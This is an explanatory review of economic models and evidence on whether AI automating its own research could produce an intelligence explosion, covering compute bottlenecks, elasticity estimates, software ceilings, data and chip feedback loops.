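| 0.7 | 5 | 650-fold | 50-fold |
| 0.83 | 32 | 1 million-fold | 4,100-fold |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 1 trillion-fold | 17 million-fold |
| 1 or more | none | no limit | no limit |

The cap affects how much the software improves far more than how long the acceleration lasts. Suppose software doubles every three months today, unlimited labour arrives on the first day, and no work is duplicated. The pace returns to today's after about 9 months if the cap is 2, and after about 17 months if the cap is 32. With the higher cap, the acceleration lasts about twice as long, but the software improves some 65,000 times as much.

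Progress starts to slow well before research effort reaches the cap. With equal weights, a 1 percent rise in labour at first raises research effort by half a percent, but the effect shrinks as labour outgrows compute. Under Forethought's median values ($\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$) and an elasticity of 0.83, progress stops accelerating once labour has grown about fivefold. The full automation that Forethought assumes would multiply labour 900-fold in one step. The returns to research would then be about 0.5 instead of 1.2, so progress would jump to a much higher speed and immediately begin to slow. The returns would stay above 1 after such a jump only if the elasticity exceeded about 0.95.

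### Evidence from four laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate this elasticity for leading AI companies. Whitfill and Wu first worked out when an explosion is possible on fixed hardware. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only the familiar condition that $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. If the elasticity is exactly 1, $(1-\gamma)\lambda$ must exceed $\beta$, which is harder. If it is below 1, $\beta$ must be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. They find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then already set off an explosion.

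Their data run to 2024 and start in 2016 for OpenAI, 2014 for DeepMind, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and the price of compute from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. They then compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and employees are good substitutes.

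By this method the elasticity is 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. But the method ignores the size of the models, and a researcher working on a large model may need larger experiments than one working on a small model. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

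The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of computation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Between 2014 and 2024, a unit of computation became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Companies are expected to do this when they can substitute compute for labor. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on an input whose price was rising, as they do when they can't manage without it.

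Neither estimate deserves much confidence. If the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the elasticity, but it fell from 2.58 to below zero. For the second version, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

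They also tested whether the results held up under other choices of data and method. With DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, the estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. With a different way of pricing compute, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe that as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though the margin of error includes 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both economists, now call the findings inconclusive.

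### Ways round the bottleneck

Davidson's main reply is that research depends on the number of experiments, and compute is only a means to run them. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level with the same chips. Both inputs would then grow during an explosion. If both grew in proportion to software efficiency, the cap would disappear, whatever the elasticity.

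The sceptic answers, as Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes, that experiments must keep up with the most advanced models to be informative, and that those models improve as algorithms do. On this view, an algorithm that makes experiments twice as efficient also makes the largest training run twice as efficient, so a laboratory can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

Forethought replies that researchers may not need experiments near the frontier if they can extrapolate from ever smaller ones. It also points out that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. This is evidence against a very low elasticity, but it is weaker than it seems because leading companies were also buying chips very quickly. Each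 might have kept up its own number of large experiments while the world's total fell.

The argument about smaller experiments depends on whether their results carry over to large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives an example of results that carry over poorly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small ones in small runs, so a laboratory that tested only small models could have underrated it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms for the main phase of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

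If researchers learn to extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of their laboratory's largest training run, they can run a thousand times as many as they could at full size. That would raise the cap a thousandfold, which could be enough for a great deal of progress. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. The cap disappears only if AI researchers can keep shrinking their experiments, relative to the largest training runs, for as long as the explosion lasts.

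AI could also get more from each experiment by removing subtle bugs, choosing more informative tests and stopping failing runs early. These gains are probably limited, because a well-designed, bug-free experiment leaves little to improve. AI systems might also do research that needs few experiments, such as writing better scaffolding, producing training data or finding algorithms by theoretical reasoning. Davidson observes that a bottleneck has to block every such route to stop an explosion, since a company will switch to whichever makes the best use of abundant labour. But the routes that need the least compute, such as scaffolding, may also run out soonest.

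Davidson doubts that estimates from other industries apply. They mostly come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. Elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to find production methods that suit their new mix of inputs, but fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in weeks. Davidson also finds a maximum speed below 10 times today's implausible, because there are many ways to use less compute. He concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

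Davidson concludes that compute would hardly matter until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. That is roughly true of the pace of progress. If no work were duplicated, a 900-fold increase in labour would make progress 10 times faster than today at an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, and 30 times faster at an elasticity of 1. But an elasticity of 0.83 can stop progress from accelerating long before labour has grown that much. Davidson's own forecast is cautious, giving a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

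### The case that compute will bind

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, expect the bottleneck to take hold early. They accept that if researchers were the only input, a software-driven explosion would be about as likely as not. But of the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had both the fastest progress and the fastest growth in experiment compute, each growing three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, though they admit it doesn't show how well labour could replace experiments. They also point out that better programming tools and laboratory equipment have automated much of research for decades with only modest effects on the pace of science.

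Erdil and Barnett use an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital, estimated for American manufacturing, and argue that at this level an explosion would fizzle out after less than a tenfold improvement. Davidson couldn't work out where this claim came from. It follows from Forethought's median values if it means that progress would stop accelerating, which would happen once labour had grown 2.2-fold. If it means that progress would fall back to today's pace, it is too pessimistic on those values, since software could first improve by a factor of 50, even allowing for duplicated work. Erdil and Barnett describe all their evidence as low-quality and don't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. A figure for factories is especially weak evidence, because AI researchers can test an idea on a model a thousandth the size, and a manufacturer of washing machines can't do anything equivalent.

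Compute can prevent an explosion even without a cap. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider an elasticity of exactly 1 but give compute more weight than Forethought does. In a competitive market, the share of a company's budget spent on an input indicates how much that input contributes. Ho and Whitfill guess that leading laboratories spend between 59 and 75 percent of their research money on compute, so they set its weight at about two-thirds. That leaves a third for labour, so they divide their estimates of the returns to research by three, which leaves every one below 1. For example, an estimate based on OpenAI's staff and spending drops from about 0.96 to 0.32.

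The weights also affect the cap, when there is one. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the cap at an elasticity of 0.83 is less than 8 instead of 32.

### What AI researchers expect

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that fast-thinking AI copies of every employee had taken over the work, again a 900-fold increase in labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate. Most of the five named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of jobs was already waiting for chips. They estimated how long various amounts of ordinary progress would then take:

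| Researcher | Years of ordinary progress → years needed with automation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 2; 10 → 4–5; 30 → 10 |
| 2 | 5 → 1.5 |
| 3 | 60 → 3 |
| 4 | 3 → 0.3; 10 → 3–4 |
| 5 | 3 → 1; 10 → 1–2 |

The speed-ups range from 1.5 to 20, but how they change over time is more relevant to how long an intelligence explosion would last. Researcher 4 expects the first three years' worth of progress to come ten times as fast as usual. A bottleneck would then slow progress, so the next seven years' worth would take about three years, only two or three times the usual pace. Researchers 1 and 5 instead expect later progress to come faster than earlier progress.

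Much of the disagreement is about small experiments. Researcher 1 thought running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental work by 5 percent, while Researcher 3 thought it would make the work ten times as fast. One of the five warned that some techniques work only in large models. Training on human feedback, for instance, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research, and the interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks.

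Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme might go five times faster with ten times more compute. If the relationship is a power law, its exponent is about 0.7, close to Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds, and a laboratory with a tenth of the compute would work at a fifth of the speed. Labour can matter a great deal too. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median answer of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

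### Testing the bottleneck

The data from Anthropic don't yet show which of these views is right. Forethought's equation, which has no cap, roughly matches METR's 1.9-fold speed-up, but so does a model with an elasticity of 0.5 and no duplicated work. Given the 12-fold productivity gain that staff reported, the second model predicts progress 1.85 times as fast, which is almost the most it allows for any amount of labour.

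Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. As this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour in place of human labour, or simply asking managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help to establish how much weight each input deserves. They would say little about the elasticity, because doubling labour has almost the same effect in every case. The table shows how much faster research would go with equal weights, fixed compute and no duplicated work:

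| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 |

An experiment therefore has to vary the amount of labour enormously, and only AI agents make that affordable. A laboratory could run Trammell's proposed test with groups of one, ten and a hundred agents on the same chips, then repeat it with ten times as many chips. If the largest group gained little from its extra members in the first test but much more in the second, a shortage of compute was limiting it. If it gained little in both, the agents were probably duplicating each other's work.

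Each group's methods would then have to be tried on much larger models, because methods that bring rapid progress on small models might fail at scale. Ho and Whitfill recommend both random compute budgets and tests of how well results from small models carry over to larger ones. They acknowledge that a test at the frontier needs as much compute as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could run one.

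*An apple picking model for AI R&D* is pessimistic about learning much from experiments in the next year or two. Today's agents probably can't do every part of AI research, and that alone would cause diminishing returns from adding more of them. A disappointing result could therefore reflect the agents' limits rather than a shortage of compute. A positive result would be easier to interpret. If a hundred agents with a fixed supply of chips made progress ten times as fast as one, and their methods also worked in large models, an elasticity as low as 0.5 would be very hard to defend.

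## How far software can improve on fixed hardware

Even a laboratory that could run every experiment it wanted would eventually run out of ways to improve its software on fixed hardware. No algorithm will give a pocket calculator the abilities of a leading scientist. The model by Davidson and Thomas Houlden that produced Forethought's median $r$ of 1.2 is the main attempt to estimate how far software is from its limit and how much of that distance an explosion would cover.

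In their scenario, a company uses AI for all of its AI research and never pauses to understand the results, check their safety or assess legal risks. Its stock of chips stays the same, and each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI by as much as it has in recent years. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute at 1, so a shortage of compute slows research but doesn't cap its speed. Four inputs then determine what happens:

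| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, $r$ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, $p$ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The third row gives progress in years at the recent pace. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so each year represents one order of magnitude.

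### Where the ceiling comes from

Forethought uses human learning efficiency as a halfway mark for software progress. A common estimate is that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ calculations while learning over a lifetime. If the first AI able to take over AI research needs 10²⁸ calculations to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Both numbers are uncertain, and the second is an assumption, so Forethought puts the gap at a factor of between 100 and 1 million.

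The rest of the estimate concerns how much more efficient than a human a learner could be. It multiplies seven possible gains:

| Improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Training on enough data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Learning only what is relevant | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
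| Combining the best human variations | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 4 orders of magnitude and the high ones to about 14. Forethought lowered the high estimate to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the 2–6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives a total of 6–16.

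The first row is based on a speculative calculation. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses and takes in perhaps one piece of data a second, or a billion in thirty years. Under Chinchilla scaling, a standard rule for training language models, a model should get about 20 pieces of data for each parameter. If synapses count as parameters, a brain would need two million times as much data as it gets. By the same rule, a smaller model trained on more data could match the brain with about 30,000 times less computation. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, so the range begins at 10.

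The second row also has an obvious basis, since an expert spends at most eight hours a day learning things relevant to the job. Forethought bases the fifth row on the large differences in ability between people, and supposes that combining many favourable mutations would produce a much more capable brain.

The other four rows, which together contribute between two and seven orders of magnitude, are mostly guesses. There are good reasons to expect some gain from each. For example, signals travel slowly through the brain, and a synapse can adjust only to what happens near it, while a training algorithm can update a whole network at once. But these reasons don't imply any particular number. In the online discussion of Forethought's paper, Davidson said he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the gains and had others review the guesses. He called the row for better learning algorithms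 especially ungrounded, because it stands for every improvement that the other rows leave out.

### How long progress keeps accelerating

Forethought's model lowers $r$ by the same amount with every doubling of software, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If $r_0$ is the value at the start and $x$ is the share of the doublings already completed, then

$$r = r_0(1-x).$$

Progress stops accelerating when $r$ falls to 1, which happens at

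$$x = 1-\frac{1}{r_0}.$$

The table shows how many years' worth of AI progress the accelerating phase delivers for different starting values and ceilings.

| $r$ at the start | Share of the distance | Ceiling 6 years away | 11 years away | 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 58% | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

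With Forethought's median values, less than two years' worth of progress occurs before the pace starts to slow. If $r$ starts at 1.2, raising the ceiling from 11 to 16 years' worth of progress adds only about ten months' worth before the slowdown. Doubling the starting value of $r$ to 2.4, with the ceiling still at 11, adds more than four and a half years' worth.

Progress continues after it stops accelerating, of course, and in the median case most of it comes then. Software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so 11 years of AI progress equal 22 years of software progress. At four doublings a year, the ceiling is 88 doublings away. (These are doublings in Forethought's sense, so there are more of them than in eleven orders of magnitude of training efficiency.)

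The first doubling takes eleven days. Progress then accelerates for about 15 doublings, which take less than five months, but its pace rises by only about 30 percent. By the end of the first year, the software has doubled around 35 times, giving a little over four years' worth of AI progress. After about two and a half years, about 48 of the 88 doublings are complete and software progress has slowed to today's pace. Those 48 doublings provide about six of the 11 years' worth of progress, and the rest come more slowly than doublings do today.

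If $r$ starts at 2.4 and the other inputs keep their median values, the accelerating phase produces 6.4 years' worth of progress in about three and a half months. By the end, software would be doubling every five hours. It seems unlikely that a company could train and test new models that fast, so the minimum time needed to produce each generation would probably slow progress earlier.

These results assume that $r$ falls in a straight line, which Forethought chose for simplicity. It acknowledges that returns might instead fall steeply well before the ceiling, perhaps because further gains required experiments too large for the available chips, or might hold up until software was within one order of magnitude of the ceiling. If $r$ stayed at 1.2 for the first ten of the 11 orders of magnitude, those ten years' worth of progress would take about ten months. The way returns decline can therefore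 matter as much as the height of the ceiling.

### What the simulations found

Forethought was uncertain about all four inputs, so it ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from its range. It also tried two variants. In one, the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking it over completely. The table gives the percentage of runs in which AI made at least three or ten years' worth of progress within a year or within four months.

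| Version | 3 years' worth in a year | 3 in four months | 10 in a year | 10 in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| Gradual automation | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The chips don't improve in these runs, so three years' worth of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress. The percentages also describe the fastest stretch of each run, so a run that made two years' worth of progress every year for five years would count as a failure, even though it made more progress overall than one that made four years' worth in a year and then stopped.

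Forethought concludes that progress could easily be three times as fast as in recent years, and possibly ten times, but not thirty times without a major change in how AI works. The conclusion about thirty times follows directly from the inputs, which cap total progress in any run of the main model at 16 years' worth.

Retraining makes little difference because its effect reverses when progress slows. The company can then let training take longer and use the gains elsewhere.

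The gradual version of Forethought's model produces ten years' worth of progress in a year more often than any other version. This is surprising because AI that speeds up research before taking it over completely should use up the easiest improvements and leave less for the explosion. Forethought raises this objection to its own main model, noting that if full automation would make software progress 30 times as fast, earlier systems may already have made it 10 times as fast.

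This is because the gradual version starts earlier and so has more favourable inputs, with a median $r$ of 1.7 and a ceiling 14 orders of magnitude away. Davidson told readers of Forethought's paper that with unchanged inputs, it gives a slower explosion. The main model is also slightly inconsistent with the gradual version. Forethought lowered $r$ from 1.7 to 1.2 on the assumption that the ceiling was ten orders of magnitude above current software. If the ceiling is 14 orders above and software covers three of them before full automation, $r$ falls only to about 1.3. The accelerating phase then delivers 2.8 years' worth of progress after automation instead of 1.8.

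Gains made before full automation still add to AI's eventual capability. They shorten the period of rapid progress that follows, but that period starts from a higher level.

### A ceiling that could be much higher

Several readers of Forethought's paper thought its range for the ceiling was far too narrow. One asked why better learning algorithms should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 3 million times, given that the known laws of physics hardly limit the answer. Another pointed out that this input determines whether the outcome is somewhat better software engineering or something close to godlike power, and suspected that any estimate of it must be nearly circular.

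Davidson accepted that a wider range would be fair and would make very large explosions more likely. When he reran the model with up to 16 orders of magnitude beyond human learning instead of 10, the chance of three years' worth of progress in a year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' worth rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of 15 years' worth in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10 percent.

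One argument for the lower ceiling was weaker than it looked. Epoch had found that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell a hundredfold in three years, but it hadn't confidently found a much larger improvement anywhere. Epoch was measuring how much computation it takes to reproduce an old model, and that amount must stop falling fairly soon, since some minimum is always necessary. Forethought's ceiling is about how good a model can become with a fixed amount of computation, and Davidson knew of no measurements of that.

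A reader also noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas most of the improvement needed to reach Forethought's ceiling would come after software had matched the human brain. He estimated that conventional computing could become about six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than the brain before reaching a physical limit. That figure falls within Forethought's range for learning, but it measures energy efficiency, and there is no known reason why the two should match.

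Davidson's better argument is that ten orders of magnitude is comparable to all the progress computing hardware has ever made, and he thinks there is a good chance that $r$ would fall below 1 along the way. A higher ceiling might then not prolong the acceleration much. Even if the ceiling were 22 orders of magnitude away, the top of the range in his second set of runs, a starting $r$ of 1.2 would allow acceleration for only 3.7 years' worth of progress.

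Another reader objected to treating more capable AI as if it were more copies of the same AI. A few months into an explosion, the best AI researchers might have ideas that no number of human researchers could have had. Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from greater ability. The model allows for this because each further step in ability speeds up research by the same percentage, however far beyond the human level it goes. With his median values, training AI with ten times the effective compute makes research four times as fast. A separate calculation, based partly on how much faster researchers thought a laboratory staffed with top experts would work, gave only 2.2 times. He took this as a sign that he might have given ability too much weight. But he found it plausible that the first mind to surpass every human would gain more than this calculation suggests, because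 the ideas that only it finds easy would still be undiscovered.

### Gains that need growing hardware

Whatever the ceiling, the model assumes that software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips much as it has on a rapidly growing one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where past gains came from. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues had estimated that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

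Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements had raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network, made small models only about eight times as efficient to train. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 22 times, but improvements that work well alone often overlap. Adding published estimates for the changes they couldn't test brought the total to 76 times, far below 22,000.

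They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the scale of training. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They estimated the advantage at 352 times for the computing budgets of 2023. Chinchilla scaling, which trains models on more data for their size, added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360 times, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 percent of that on a logarithmic scale.

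If scale matters this much, software can seem to improve even when nobody has discovered anything. Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year with more and more computing power. Its software becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Estimates of $r$ that attribute such gains to research are too high.

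The effect on a fixed stock of chips could be large. With about 10¹⁶ calculations, roughly what a notable language model used in 2013, the same innovations would have made training only about 20 times as efficient, which is 4.3 doublings instead of 11.7. Forethought reduced $r$ to 9/16 of its previous value to allow for fixed hardware, but based that adjustment on image recognition. Using the ratio of 4.3 to 11.7 instead would lower its median $r$ from 1.2 to about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start.

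In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean in the extreme. The usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency $A$ by training compute $T$ to get capability, so $C = A \times T$. They contrast it with

$$C = \min(A,T)\times T.$$

If $T$ stays at 100, improving $A$ from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving $A$ further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

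The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so they extrapolated far beyond their experiments to get their figure for 2023. A small error in the slope would change that figure a great deal. They also left out reinforcement learning and recent reasoning models.

A company that already has many chips can benefit from innovations that work best at large scale. If its AI researchers discovered something that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, the company could use it at once and gain a factor of hundreds in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues' results do, however, undermine the assumption that progress would be smooth. If most of a decade's gains came from two changes, an explosion on fixed hardware might advance in a few large jumps, with long waits between them unless AI found such ideas much more often than people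 have.

### Training data

Much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may have come from better training data. The term usually covers all progress that growth in computing power doesn't explain, including gains from data, and Beren Millidge objects to it for this reason in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also considers it possible that better data account for most software progress, and warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change estimates of that progress by almost a factor of ten.

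Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used small experiments to compare the effects of changes in models and in data. The model changes were those in design and training between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a more recent open model. The data changed from about nine billion tokens (words or parts of words) taken from web pages popular on Reddit to far larger collections that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. A naive reading of their results is that better data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024, and that the work on models mattered much less.

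If that is right, past progress is a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve without new data. Companies made much of that progress by using text that people had already put on the internet, and even a million AI researchers couldn't find another supply of text that large. Davidson told readers of Forethought's paper that not thinking carefully about data was one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking about an intelligence explosion.

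The ceiling also depends on data. In Forethought's list, the gains from more data, more relevant data and better teaching material add up to 2–8.5 orders of magnitude. If AI couldn't produce such data, the potential gain over human learning would fall from 4–14 orders of magnitude to about 2–5.5, before adjusting for overlap.

But AI can produce some of the data it needs. Davidson suggests that it could build virtual environments to practise in, or attempt tasks and learn from its successes. He says internet text is poor material for teaching practical skills, so AI systems with plenty of time might design much better courses for their successors. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering the text used in the main phase of training to give only a one-time gain, but think producing data for later training may be easier to automate. They also cite an argument by Ho and colleagues that most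 algorithmic improvements let models learn more from the same data, in which case data might never become a bottleneck.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers several forms of the objection, including the claim that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which would take years or decades to collect. After looking for a bottleneck strong enough to stop progress from accelerating, its author remained sceptical that one exists, though he expects data to slow an explosion down.

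### Tasks that are easy to check

AI can make its own training data most easily where it can check the answers. A computer can test a program or verify a mathematical proof, but there is no quick test of a business strategy or a theory of history. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that are enough to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most other work requires. Because the feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, AI software could improve faster and faster while AI became only slowly better at everything else.

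In their equations, this happens if each percentage gain in efficiency adds less to broad capabilities than the last. They think this is plausible in practical fields that lack suitable data, since computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems but are of little use elsewhere. Such an explosion might produce solutions to famous problems in mathematics and new materials, but little progress in fields where results are harder to judge.

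Forethought's model treats all software as a single quantity, so it can't represent this outcome. If it happened, the model's 11 years' worth of progress would apply to programming and mathematics, and much less would reach other fields.

The same problem may occur within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to test, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of networks, which a company can judge only by training them. The possible gains from making models run faster are fairly limited, while new designs have brought some of the largest gains in the past.

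Progress on easily checked tasks could still lead to progress on other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system built only to do well on benchmarks might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would help most in fields where good training data are scarce.

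## New chips, factories and energy

The software scenarios hold computing power ($C$) fixed, so only $A$ can rise in Ord's equation $L = CA$. If AI also speeds up the design and manufacture of chips, $C$ rises too, and progress could continue after software reaches its limit. But building factories takes longer than rewriting programs.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide the process into three feedback loops:

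| Loop | What goes in | What comes out | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research by AI systems | Better algorithms and data | About three months to train a new model |
| Chip technology | AI research on chips and the machines that make them | Better chips from the same factories | Months to refit factories, and many more to print a stock of chips |
| Chip production | Robot labour in mines, transport, construction and factories | More chips | Years to build new factories |

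In a *software intelligence explosion*, the software loop is enough by itself. An *AI-technology explosion* also needs AI to improve the chips, though people could still build the factories. A *full-stack explosion* needs robots to expand chip production as well.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have all the data on how their own researchers do it. Chip research depends more on skills that experienced engineers at other companies pass on to apprentices, and it requires physical experiments. Chip production requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

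A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks. But Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has recently doubled about every 12 months, which suggests that factories would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist. A company could benefit sooner by devoting more of the new chips to its largest training runs. Improving lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, takes longer because the Dutch company ASML has to build new machines and chipmakers have to install them before they can produce any improved chips.

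### Whether hardware would accelerate

Forethought gives rough odds that each loop would sustain accelerating progress, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The table also shows Forethought's estimates of how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

| Loop | Chance alone | Chance with the loops above it | Room alone | Room with the loops above it |
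|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% | 5 | 23 |

The estimate for chip technology starts from the historical record, in which each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, so $r$ was about 5. The transistor figures that Thorstad cites give a similar value, with about 21 doublings in transistor counts for four doublings in research effort.

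Forethought lowers this to 3 by assuming that thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs. It then doubles the figure to 6 to account for gains in capability, as it did for software. Finally, it lowers $r$ to 4 because the easiest improvements will already be gone. If that estimate were reliable, acceleration would be almost certain, so odds of only 65 percent imply considerable doubt about the estimate. Some experts think the current kind of chip is approaching fundamental limits.

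If $r$ started at 4 and fell in a straight line to zero at the ceiling, as in Forethought's software model, progress in chips would accelerate for three-quarters of the way, or 4.5 of the six orders of magnitude. But Forethought sees room for only about two orders of magnitude with current technology, in which case progress would accelerate for only 1.5 orders of magnitude.

The argument for chip production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so output doubles whenever inputs do and $r$ equals 1. Any improvement in the robots raises $r$. Scarce minerals could lower $r$ if each extra tonne took more work to extract, although innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

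Even if production is sure to accelerate, it can take decades to grow very large. Suppose the first doubling of chip output takes two years. A 100,000-fold increase requires about 17 doublings, which would take 34 years at a constant pace. If each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the one before, the whole increase takes about 23 years. If each takes 20 percent less, it takes about ten years.

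Forethought adds the values of $r$ when several loops run together, which follows from $L = CA$. Suppose doubling cumulative research brings 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.7 doublings of chip quality. AI labour then doubles 1.3 times, so progress accelerates even though neither loop could sustain acceleration alone.

Forethought puts the odds of acceleration from the software and chip technology loops together at 75 percent. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one could accelerate alone would be 82 percent, but Forethought expects their strengths to be correlated. For example, if extra intelligence does little to speed up research, every loop will be weak.

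Adding the values is also little help in predicting the first months of an explosion, because factories won't yet have made the chips that AI designs. Until they do, the software feedback loop has to sustain itself without them.

### The innovation-network model

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, research in one sector can raise the productivity of research in others, so better chips help software researchers and better software helps chip designers. In a second, economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns.

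*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the model by the same economists, expresses the condition in money. Every dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar in output. Whether it does depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each field of technology, and the share of tasks AI has taken over in each sector.

A much simplified version of the condition shows how these pieces fit together:

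$$r_S f_S + r_H f_H + f_Y > 1$$

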